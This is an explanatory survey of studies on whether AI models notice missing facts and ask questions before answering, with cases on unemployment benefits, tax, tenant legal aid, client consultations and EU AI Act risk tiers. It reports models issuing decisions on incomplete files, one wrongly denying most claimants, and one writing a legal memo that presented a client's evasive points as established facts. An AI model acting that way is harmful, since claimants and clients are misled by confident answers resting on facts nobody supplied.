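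A simple instruction to first check for missing information made a large difference. The DeepSeek model then acted on 93% of the gaps it noticed, and the Qwen model on 90%. Both still answered about 99% of the complete questions. The instruction mostly fixed the DeepSeek model's failure to act on gaps it noticed, but the model still noticed only 57% of the gaps, up from 45%, and most of its remaining errors came from gaps it never mentioned.

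### Choosing the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify the one missing fact they need to solve a problem. The model picks a question from a list. In the logic problems, it must work out whether Alice has a particular trait, given some of her other traits and rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The planning problems involve stacking blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. There are also school mathematics problems with a number removed.

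OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question in 91% of the math word problems, but in only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. GPT-4o scored 87%, 27% and 24%. The math problems averaged between three and four variables, while the logic problems had 38 variables and 48 rules. A benefit scheme with many linked conditions is probably closer to the logic problems.

A model that can solve a problem when given every fact may still fail to identify which fact is missing. On planning problems that GPT-4o could solve with the fact restored, it picked the right question only 33% of the time. Its score on logic problems also stayed at 27% when limited to those it could solve with the fact restored, but that result is weaker evidence because a model could pass this check by guessing. The answers were true or false, and a model had to get only one of several versions right. Even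 Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 96% of the problems.

Noticing and choosing were only loosely related, with a rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.29 (1 would mean they always rose together). When the researchers allowed "not sure" as a reply to planning problems, GPT-4o gave it 0.7% of the time, although 42% of the problems lacked a necessary fact. In Su and Cardie's questions, models tended to attribute ambiguity to people or things sharing a name, while human annotators more often attributed it to scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War meant a continent, a front or one battle.

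A conventional search program that explored up to ten steps found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems. If a town wrote its rules in a formal language, a program like this could choose the question and the model could phrase it. QuestBench lists the possible questions, which makes the task easier than a real conversation, where the tenant's assistant would have to come up with the question about the landlord on its own.

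### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 and 2025. Some later models ask fairly often when they work as agents and have a tool for contacting the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing details, running each through 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude asked its first halfway through, by which point an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

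*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on database and programming tasks that lacked necessary information. With the information supplied at the start, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. If they instead had to decide when to ask for it, the best model solved 38%. On the programming tasks, the success rate fell from 64–88% to at most 12%. The GPT models asked about few of the missing facts and usually went straight to work. Gaps were slightly easier to recognize in the database tasks. In the programming tasks, the models filled gaps with common practice, even when that was wrong for the project.

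*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), the newest study, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by an average of just 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. A missing option differs from a missing fact about someone's case, but the result suggests that a high abstention rate doesn't by itself show good judgment.

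### Do models ask more when mistakes cost more?

Few of these researchers told the models what the consequences of a mistake would be, and in most of the tests a wrong guess would have done little harm. Someone who asks who played Annie may well prefer a quick guess to a question about which film they mean. So we can't conclude from low rates of asking about trivia that a model would guess as freely about a benefits claim, let alone a medical emergency.

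*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people tended to seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. Language models respond less sensibly to stated penalties. Wang and colleagues found this for abstention, as did Moon, and *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for asking an expert.

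You et al. gave seven open models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one earned nothing, and consulting carried a stated penalty. At the highest penalty, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5 points or less even when the expert was right, so a wrong guess would have scored better. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. In a wider run of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, at least 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at that penalty.

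The researchers also tried deducting points for the model's own wrong answers instead of for consulting, which is closer to raising the stakes of a misclassification. The models adjusted less than the scoring warranted, and Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B adjusted in the wrong direction.

Models asked too much here but hardly at all in Su and Cardie's test, probably in part because You and colleagues listed consulting as a numbered option, while Su and Cardie only requested an answer. Moon's "I abstain" line had a similar effect. Whether a model asks may depend more on whether the prompt offers that option than on the value of the answer. You and colleagues also turned reasoning off in the seven main models, which may have made it harder for them to use the costs.

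Reasoning did help in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026). Models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, then chose between acting on the prediction and referring the case to a person. Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62% of the time. Telling it that an error was four times as bad as a referral raised this only to 64%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% when told the same thing, and to 87% when it also reasoned more.

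This doesn't necessarily conflict with AbstentionBench, where reasoning made models abstain less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompts stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, so the models had both numbers they needed, while the tenant's message contains neither.

A referral also defers the decision instead of asking the user a question, and the expert in the study by You and colleagues supplied a whole answer rather than a missing fact. No published experiment appears to vary the penalty for a wrong category and count the questions a model asks the user. For the town with the balconies, such an experiment would measure how much more often its assistant asks about the underside when the penalty for a missed danger is 100 instead of 10.

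## Can a model tell that a legal or benefits case lacks a fact?

In the United States, officials called adjudicators decide claims for unemployment benefits, and much of their work is finding out what happened. In Colorado, a worker fired for misconduct may lose her benefits, depending on how serious the conduct was and whether she intended it. Claimants often don't know that these facts matter, and employers may allege misconduct without giving details. The adjudicator has to judge whether the file contains enough to decide the claim or whether to ask for more.

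Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether AI systems can tell when a case lacks a fact needed to decide it. Colorado's labor department let them study the guide it uses to train adjudicators, and they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". They tested three models from late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3) and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and guidance, which set out the rules that make a fact decisive.

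### Decisions on incomplete files

The systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly. On the incomplete cases, they correctly deferred only 8% to 30% of the time, with an average of 15%. In one example, an employer fired a claimant for using a controlled drug at work without a prescription. The systems reached the right decision when the description covered all five requirements in the statute, but they still gave a decision when it covered only four.

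The models had the most trouble noticing a single missing fact. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases that lacked four facts, but Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7% of those that lacked one. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to err against the claimant, and a wrong denial leaves someone without income while they are out of work. It declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

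The prompt probably lowered these scores, because it required a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't list "inconclusive" as a possible answer. Moon's experiments had already shown how much difference offering that option makes. Still, an official who types an ordinary question into a chatbot may not think to offer it either.

### What stronger instructions cost

Afane and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt instructing the models to go through each legal requirement, answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, and specify what was missing. The prompt also instructed them to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the description stated otherwise. Without that assumption, a cautious model could have found something missing in almost every case.

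The percentages of correct answers were:

| System | Complete, standard prompt | Complete, stricter prompt | Incomplete, standard prompt | Incomplete, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 88 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 68 | 30 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | not tested | 8 | not tested |

With the stricter prompt, GPT 5.2 did much better on incomplete cases but worse at deciding complete ones. Over the whole test, it made about 83 fewer premature decisions and about 19 more errors on complete cases. An agency would prefer the original prompt only if it considered an added error more than four times as bad as a premature decision.

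Afane and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between deciding and deferring, but it was much weaker in the other models. Gemini 3 gained 50 percentage points on incomplete cases and lost only 2 on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, though it still decided more than half of the cases it should have deferred.

Methods meant to improve reasoning didn't remove the trade-off in GPT 5.2. When the model reasoned step by step under the stricter prompt, it got 87% of the complete cases right but only 57% of the incomplete ones. Four other methods, including one that had several copies of the model debate the answer, scored between 49% and 64% on incomplete cases. Explicitly telling the model to look for gaps raised all five methods' scores on incomplete cases to between 84% and 96%, but lowered their scores on complete cases to between 50% and 74%. Most of these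 changes made the model more likely to decide or more likely to defer, but not much better at telling complete cases from incomplete ones.

### Checking the facts against a list

Their own method, SPEC, makes the model look for gaps before it decides. The system first retrieves the relevant passages of the law and the adjudicators' guide, keeping the exact wording. It then calls the model three times. The first call turns the passages into a checklist without assessing the case. The second compares each item with the stated facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. The third corrects any items wrongly marked as satisfied and judges which remaining gaps could change the outcome. If any could, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs.

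The method accepts facts in the description unless another stated fact contradicts them. It doesn't treat an omission as evidence that something didn't happen. If the claimant and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, the method treats the disagreement as a gap that someone has to investigate.

One of the paper's cases concerns a claimant who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. The claimant must meet two requirements: the reduction was unreasonable, and the claimant objected and didn't accept the new terms. The guide also lists considerations for judging whether a reduction was unreasonable. Applying SPEC's rules to this case gives roughly the following checklist:

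| Item | What the description provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cut affect only this worker, or everyone in the same class? | Nothing | Gap |
| Did similar workers accept it? | Nothing | Gap |
| What was the employer's financial position? | "Budget constraints", with no details | Partly addressed |
| What were economic conditions like? | The local pay range | Partly addressed |
| Was the loss only overtime or shift pay? | The hourly rate itself fell | Doesn't apply |
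| Did the claimant object and refuse the new terms? | The claimant quit within a week | Not stated |

The 29% cut left the claimant's pay well below the local range, so a quick reader could easily call the claimant eligible. But the cut may look more reasonable if the employer reduced everyone's pay and the other workers accepted it. Whether the claimant objected is harder to judge. Quitting so soon suggests an objection, and the reviewing call may accept facts that reasonably follow from stated ones. So the method still relies on inference, but only after identifying the specific fact to infer. An adjudicator could settle much of this by asking whether colleagues took the same cut and whether the claimant told the employer that the new pay was unacceptable.

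Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones right. The same model with only the stricter prompt got 44% of the incomplete cases right. When Afane and colleagues combined SPEC's three jobs into a single call, it scored 75% on incomplete cases and 83% on complete ones. Most of the improvement on incomplete cases therefore didn't require separate calls, and it may have come from the checklist. Combining only the second and third jobs lowered the score on incomplete cases from 89% to 70%, so a separate review helped catch gaps. Using fixed instructions instead of having SPEC write new ones for each question lowered that score from 89% to 83%.

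SPEC's results still depended on the model. It decided more often and missed more gaps with Gemini 3, while it deferred more often with GPT 5.2, even on complete cases.

### Missing numbers and conflicting facts

Models notice some missing legal facts more readily. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models US tax cases and told them to return either the tax due or no answer. When they removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, GPT-5.2 abstained in 60% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 85%. The option to give no answer probably helped. A model also can't do the arithmetic without the income, whereas it can call a pay cut unreasonable without knowing who else took it. Even so, Qwen3.7-Plus abstained in only 27% of the cases with a missing number and often returned a tax bill of $0.

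Contradictions were harder for the models to catch while calculating. The researchers added statements that conflicted with the original description, such as that a couple filed their taxes jointly when they had been described as filing separately. The four models that were most accurate on the original cases abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory ones and repeated their original answer on 63% to 76%. But when asked in a separate call only to check the facts, the same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

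This check would be a poor way to find missing facts. Across the six models, it labeled 80% of the unaltered cases incomplete, often because they didn't mention itemized deductions or whether the taxpayer was blind. The people who wrote the cases expected readers to assume ordinary values for those details, though a strict reading of the tax code might require them. The stricter Colorado prompt reduced this problem by stating which ordinary facts the model could assume.

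### When most files are incomplete

Afane and colleagues created their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. Real files also contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. Lou and Shin describe a survey in which US judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave out important facts and bury others in a confusing story. The Colorado questions leave out facts but don't present the remaining ones in a confusing way.

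Real files may also be incomplete more often. Afane and colleagues cite a pilot project, described by Magesh, Martin and colleagues in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, in which Colorado adjudicators looked for more facts in 87% of claims. They suggest that SPEC's advantage would be even larger with that mix of cases. Its lead over the standard prompt would grow, since Sonnet 4.5's overall score with that prompt would fall from 42% to about 18%. But GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt would rise from 80% to about 87%, reducing SPEC's lead over it from 9 points to 2. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would also score 87%.

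The accuracy scores measure only whether the system answered "inconclusive", not whether it identified the right missing facts, which matters more for an agency with so many incomplete files. Afane and colleagues also didn't test SPEC in a live exchange, where an adjudicator could obtain a fact and run the case again. The Colorado pilot does involve adjudicators, and its tool helps them with complex fact-finding but leaves the judgment to them, according to Stanford RegLab's *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* (2026).

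### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

Identifying a missing fact does little good if an agency then treats an unanswered question as an answer. Michigan's unemployment agency did this between 2013 and 2015 with MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud using fixed rules rather than a language model. MiDAS did ask claimants questions, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, although Afane and colleagues describe it as a system that decided without detecting that it lacked information.

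When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's wage records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated the mistake was unintentional. Intent was a decisive fact, but the program had no way to determine it.

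Some claimants said they never saw the questions. They had moved, or had stopped checking their online accounts after their benefits ended. One of them, Michelle Davison, later gave the agency her new address, but it didn't send the questionnaire again before issuing another fraud finding. She eventually won her appeal.

The agency also inferred weekly wages from quarterly totals. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Spreading her $6,500 over 13 weeks makes it look as though she earned $500 in every week she claimed. In one case before the court, the agency's notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

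Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that a state review of some of them found 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to decisions made by the computer. The error rate was lower, but still high, in cases where staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 such cases it reviewed that year. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15%, it had since contacted the claimant and obtained new information.

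The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 and seized his tax refund while his protest was unresolved. Three months later, after reviewing the information he had submitted, the agency concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money. The court later allowed him to seek damages. The state eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval.

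The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In a separate settlement, it agreed to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants and to have employers supply wage records that it could match to particular weeks (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

### Too many questions in Missouri

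An assistant that can question people directly may make the opposite mistake. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) describe one they built for legal-aid programs in Missouri, where tenants may wait hours on the phone to find out whether they qualify for a free lawyer. A tenant describes the problem, and the model replies that the tenant probably qualifies, doesn't qualify, or needs to answer another question. Anyone can still call the program for a full interview.

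The study tested eight models available in 2024, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 48 cases that combined 16 tenants' stories with the rules of three programs. Only five of the cases needed a question. Across all eight models, a question was necessary 40 times, and the models asked it 25 times. They also asked 83 unnecessary questions, so their ask precision, the share of their questions that were necessary, was about 23%.

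The models wrongly accepted tenants 49 times and wrongly turned them away three times. This was close to what Steenhuis and Westermann wanted, because they had written the prompt mainly to avoid rejecting eligible people. A wrongly accepted tenant would take up some staff time, while a wrongly rejected one might give up on getting help. These older models asked far too often, while the newer ones in Colorado rarely deferred under the standard prompt. Their instructions may explain the difference more than their age does.

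GPT-4-turbo had the best balance, asking four of the five necessary questions and five unnecessary ones. The researchers had refined the prompt on that model, which probably gave it an advantage. At least one of its apparent mistakes was a labeling error by the researchers. They had marked a tenant as ineligible after her landlord threatened to evict her over a support animal. GPT-4-turbo asked where she lived and whether the landlord had gone to court. When the researchers reread the rules, they found that the program accepted Kansas City tenants at risk of eviction even before a court case, so her eligibility depended on whether she lived there.

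Steenhuis and Westermann also played tenants who revealed their situation a little at a time. A supervising attorney at one of the programs read the 11 conversations and judged the final result correct in 73% of them. The attorney found that the tool had missed follow-up questions in 63%, yet gave it full marks for satisfaction. The researchers suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, which may require facts that the tool didn't need to screen for basic eligibility.

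### Recording facts without testing them

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in longer consultations, using 461 Chinese and US court cases. In each case, a simulated user plays the client, relying on what the client believed rather than what the court found. The model being tested can exchange up to ten messages with the client before writing a legal memo. Legal experts listed the facts that mattered and the follow-up questions a lawyer should ask, including questions that check the client's story.

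GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. Its memos covered 84% of the facts, but it asked only 58% of the questions on the experts' lists. The gap was wider for GLM-5.1, which covered 77% of the facts and asked 36% of the questions. A model can learn many facts just by letting the client talk, so good coverage doesn't mean it checked them. That matters because about two-thirds of the facts in these cases were in dispute.

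In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 advised a client who claimed that an employer had not paid a performance bonus. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in it, but it addressed none of the legal issues on the experts' list. The model accepted the client's view that the bonus was unpaid wages without first establishing whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to it.

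Zhang and colleagues also ran every case with four kinds of client. The models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or relied heavily on the lawyer's guidance than with cooperative clients. Clients who challenged the lawyer reduced performance much less. Simulated clients keep to one manner throughout, while a real person might speak freely about money and become evasive about family.

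Kimi-K2.6 advised a reluctant client in a dispute over an online report about a family. The client gave short, evasive answers about where the report came from and whether the report had obscured the face in a photo. In its memo, Kimi-K2.6 treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable, instead of listing these points as unknown. Both assumptions strengthened the client's case.

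## What must be known to place an AI system in a legal risk tier?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on others and places few or no requirements on most. A company that makes or uses AI has to work out for itself which tier its system falls in, and it may well ask an assistant. Suppose someone writes, "Our software helps HR teams handle job applications. Which risk tier is it in?" The user hasn't said what "helps" and "handle" mean, so the software could be prohibited, high-risk or almost unregulated.

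### The sequence of tests

The Act's tests run in a fixed order. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current wording. The first test is whether the Act applies. It covers systems sold or used in the EU, and systems elsewhere whose output is used there, with exemptions for military purposes and scientific research. The product must also be an "AI system", which roughly means that it infers how to produce its output instead of only following fixed rules.

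Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

A system that isn't prohibited can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only if the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and access to services such as credit. Under employment, it includes AI for recruiting or selecting people, such as systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

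Article 6(3) lets a system on that list out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment on the list.

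None of these exceptions applies to a system that *profiles* people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their likely job performance.

Article 50 requires transparency in some situations. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark synthetic images and text. Many guides call this the "limited-risk" tier, but the duties can also apply to a high-risk system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) omits this tier from its list for a similar reason, citing legal scholarship that doesn't regard it as a distinct level of risk.

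### What the HR description leaves open

Each of the following facts is consistent with the original message:

| What the software does | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infers candidates' emotions from interview videos | Article 5 | Prohibited |
| Ranks candidates by predicted suitability | Annex III; profiling rules out the exceptions | High-risk |
| Only finds duplicate applications | Annex III, with the exception for a narrow procedural task | Outside the high-risk tier |
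| Answers candidates' questions in a chat window | Article 50 | A transparency duty, whatever the tier |
| Only follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote | Definition of an AI system | Outside the Act |

The first row depends on interpreting the workplace ban to cover job candidates, who don't work there yet. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but a job interview is unlikely to qualify.

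The third row describes one of the Act's own examples of a narrow procedural task. The system's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must still document why it considers the system exempt and register it in an EU database.

If a user says that a person always makes the final decision, an assistant should not treat that as enough to rule out the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give it little weight. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it can't take a ranking tool off the Annex III list. It can help to show that a task is only preparatory, but the provider can't leave the high-risk tier just by requiring a person to approve the output.

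The company may also describe only one part of a larger product. Suppose one module converts CVs into a standard format and another ranks them. The European Commission's draft assesses such combinations as a whole, so having a harmless task of its own doesn't exempt the formatting module. It could be exempt if it were genuinely separable and didn't structure or supply information that materially influenced decisions about individual people. The assistant therefore has to find out where the formatting module's output goes.

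### Three questions, in order

The assistant doesn't need to work through every test with this user. Someone who asks for a risk tier has probably already concluded that the Act applies, so the assistant can say that it is assuming this and let the user object. It can also skip the product-safety route, since recruitment software isn't a medical device or a lift. Three questions are then usually enough:

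1. "Does any part of it infer candidates' emotions, for example from their faces or voices in interviews?"
2. "Does it score, rank, filter or otherwise assess candidates, or pass its output to something that does?"
3. "What exactly does it do with an application, and what does the HR team get from it?"

The question about emotions comes first because a mistake there would be the most serious, even if few HR products have this feature. The ban is already in force, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. If the answer is yes, the other questions are also unnecessary until the company removes the feature.

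If the software doesn't infer emotions but does score or rank people, it is high-risk. The second question, whether it scores or ranks people, covers both the Annex III list and profiling, because scoring someone's suitability means evaluating them using their personal data. The four exceptions therefore don't need to be discussed.

The assistant needs to ask the third question only if the first two answers are "no". If the software finds duplicates, it is outside the high-risk tier. If it targets job advertisements at particular people, it is still on the Annex III list and probably profiles them too. The assistant can ask about chat windows and generated text last, because the answer would add duties without changing the tier.

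Some answers may still leave the classification in doubt. Software that sets aside every application without a CV filters applications, but it hardly evaluates anyone. Its provider could call this a narrow procedural task, while a rejected candidate could reply that the software decided the outcome. The assistant has the facts in this case, and the remaining doubt is about the rule. For doubtful cases, the Commission's draft refers providers to the AI Act Service Desk, its help service, and to the national authorities that enforce the Act. The assistant should refer the user to them too, and describe the disputed function so that the user knows what to ask.

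The assistant could also give a conditional answer in its first reply, saying that the software is prohibited if it infers emotions, high-risk if it assesses candidates, and probably outside the high-risk tier otherwise. This is brief and useful, but it tells the user which answer leads to the lightest duties. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems steer them into a lower tier. A product manager who has just read that ranking candidates brings heavier duties may decide that her software merely "organizes" them. Withholding the rule wouldn't prevent this, since the law is public. Asking for concrete details, such as what appears on the recruiter's screen, is better because they are harder to distort than a label.

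### When the provider's own description is vague

Classification depends mainly on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system in these materials as suitable for a broad range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

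A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid this result. Suppose the terms prohibit customers from using the software to rank candidates, but the sales page promises to "put your best applicants on top". Under the draft, the sales page would make the exclusion ineffective.

However, the assistant shouldn't apply this rule to the user's message. One vague sentence from a user isn't the provider's documentation, and the actual manual may limit the software to finding duplicates. Replying "high-risk" because the message is vague would be premature, even if it errs on the side of caution. The assistant should ask for the manual and the sales page, or look them up if they are public. Reading them would also show whether the user had understated what the product does.

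The Commission published this draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An assistant that relies on the draft should say that it is neither final nor binding, especially when the answer depends on the rule about broad descriptions.

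### What the tier means today

A correct label can still mislead the user if the assistant has the wrong dates. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A model trained before July 2026 may well tell the maker of a ranking tool that they are already breaking the law, so the assistant should look up the date.

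The other parts of the Act haven't moved in the same way. Eight of the nine prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers already selling systems that generate content had until 2 December to start marking that content.

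The date the software first went on sale affects what the company has to do, but not which tier the software is in. If a ranking tool is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, the high-risk duties don't apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The prohibitions apply whenever the system went on sale.

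The other fact is whether the company made the software or only uses it, because providers and users have different duties. A company can become a provider without meaning to. If an HR department takes a general-purpose chatbot that isn't high-risk and adapts it to rank applicants, it may take on the provider's obligations. An assistant should raise these matters if the user asks what to do next, but not if she only wants to know the tier.

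### How 78 practitioners answered the questions

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes a web tool, built at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, that turns the Act into a fixed set of eleven questions. The tool follows a decision tree and gives the risk category at the end. Two legal experts checked the wording. Like Colorado's checklists for unemployment claims, the tool makes it hard to overlook a legal requirement, so it might seem safer than an assistant that chooses its own questions.

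The study involved 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, 11 people each classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions, a system that detects fights on trains, and one that controls heating and ventilation in buildings. The researchers then improved the tool, and another 67 people used it alone while the software recorded how long they took and which help they opened.

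The participants in the first phase often couldn't tell whether their product was an "AI system", and they were unsure what counted as "direct interaction" with a person or as synthetic content. The term "safety component" was especially difficult because other EU laws define it differently, so an engineer who knew it from machinery rules could apply the wrong meaning without noticing.

Several participants understood the wording of the tool's question about prohibited practices but considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. This often led to the wrong category. A similar mistake with an HR product would be to report a video interview tool as an emotion recognition system because someone could, in theory, add that function.

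The distinction has since become less clear. The ninth prohibition can cover a system that was never intended to produce the banned material, if it foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. So an assistant can't always tell users to ignore misuse when they ask about Article 5.

The hardest question in the second phase was whether EU product law covered the system and required an outside assessment. Of the 67 participants, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine of those 21 named this one. To answer it, participants needed to know the scope and procedures of about 20 other laws. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that this is far more than most practitioners can be expected to know.

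All these questions were about the participants' own products, but answering them took legal knowledge. For example, "Does your AI system perform profiling of natural persons?" asks the user to apply a legal definition. Someone whose software ranks CVs could honestly answer "no" because she associates profiling with the police, and the tool would record her misunderstanding as a fact about the product. An assistant does better to ask whether the software scores candidates and apply the definition itself. It should also ask about profiling before the exceptions, which come first in the tool's list, because the exceptions don't apply to ranking software.

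The 2026 regulation makes the difficult term "safety component" easier to ask about. Under it, AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For the heating and ventilation system, the assistant could now ask, "Could anyone be hurt if it failed?" An engineer can answer that much more easily than they can interpret the legal term.

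Participants opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help. Links to the text of the Act were the least useful. Only six of the 67 participants clicked to see an expert's contact details, but the availability of an expert received the highest rating in the final survey. The ratings were divided, which suggests that most people didn't need an expert and a few needed one badly. Participants answered more confidently when they had a clear account of the product's purpose, functions and users, which is a reason to let people describe the product in their own words before asking any yes-or-no questions. They often struggled to classify a product at all if it was unfinished or had many uses.

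Half of those who answered a survey after the first phase felt confident using the tool without assistance. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how often participants reached the correct tier, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified. They observed that people who were unsure about a question sometimes answered it anyway. A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" encourages this, whereas an assistant can accept "I don't know" and then ask a simpler question or leave the category open.

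### Tests that supply every fact

Language models have done well at sorting AI systems into tiers when the description is complete. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, published 339 short scenarios divided among four tiers. They tested Mistral Small 3.2, a mid-sized model from 2025, with access to relevant articles of the Act. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

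| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The scores for the top two tiers are weak evidence of how the model would handle the HR message. Each prompt specified the company's role, the field it worked in, the type of system, the input data and the intended use. The HR message gives the field and part of the input data, but almost nothing about the intended use, which matters most. The model also had to answer with a single word, so it couldn't have asked a question even if it had noticed a gap.

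The scenarios contained strong hints about their intended tier. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote them after being told which tier to aim for and, for the prohibited tier, to include explicit violations. One scenario describes a "subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers without their awareness. A real vendor would more likely mention "personalized audio for retail", and an assistant would have to ask what the audio was meant to do.

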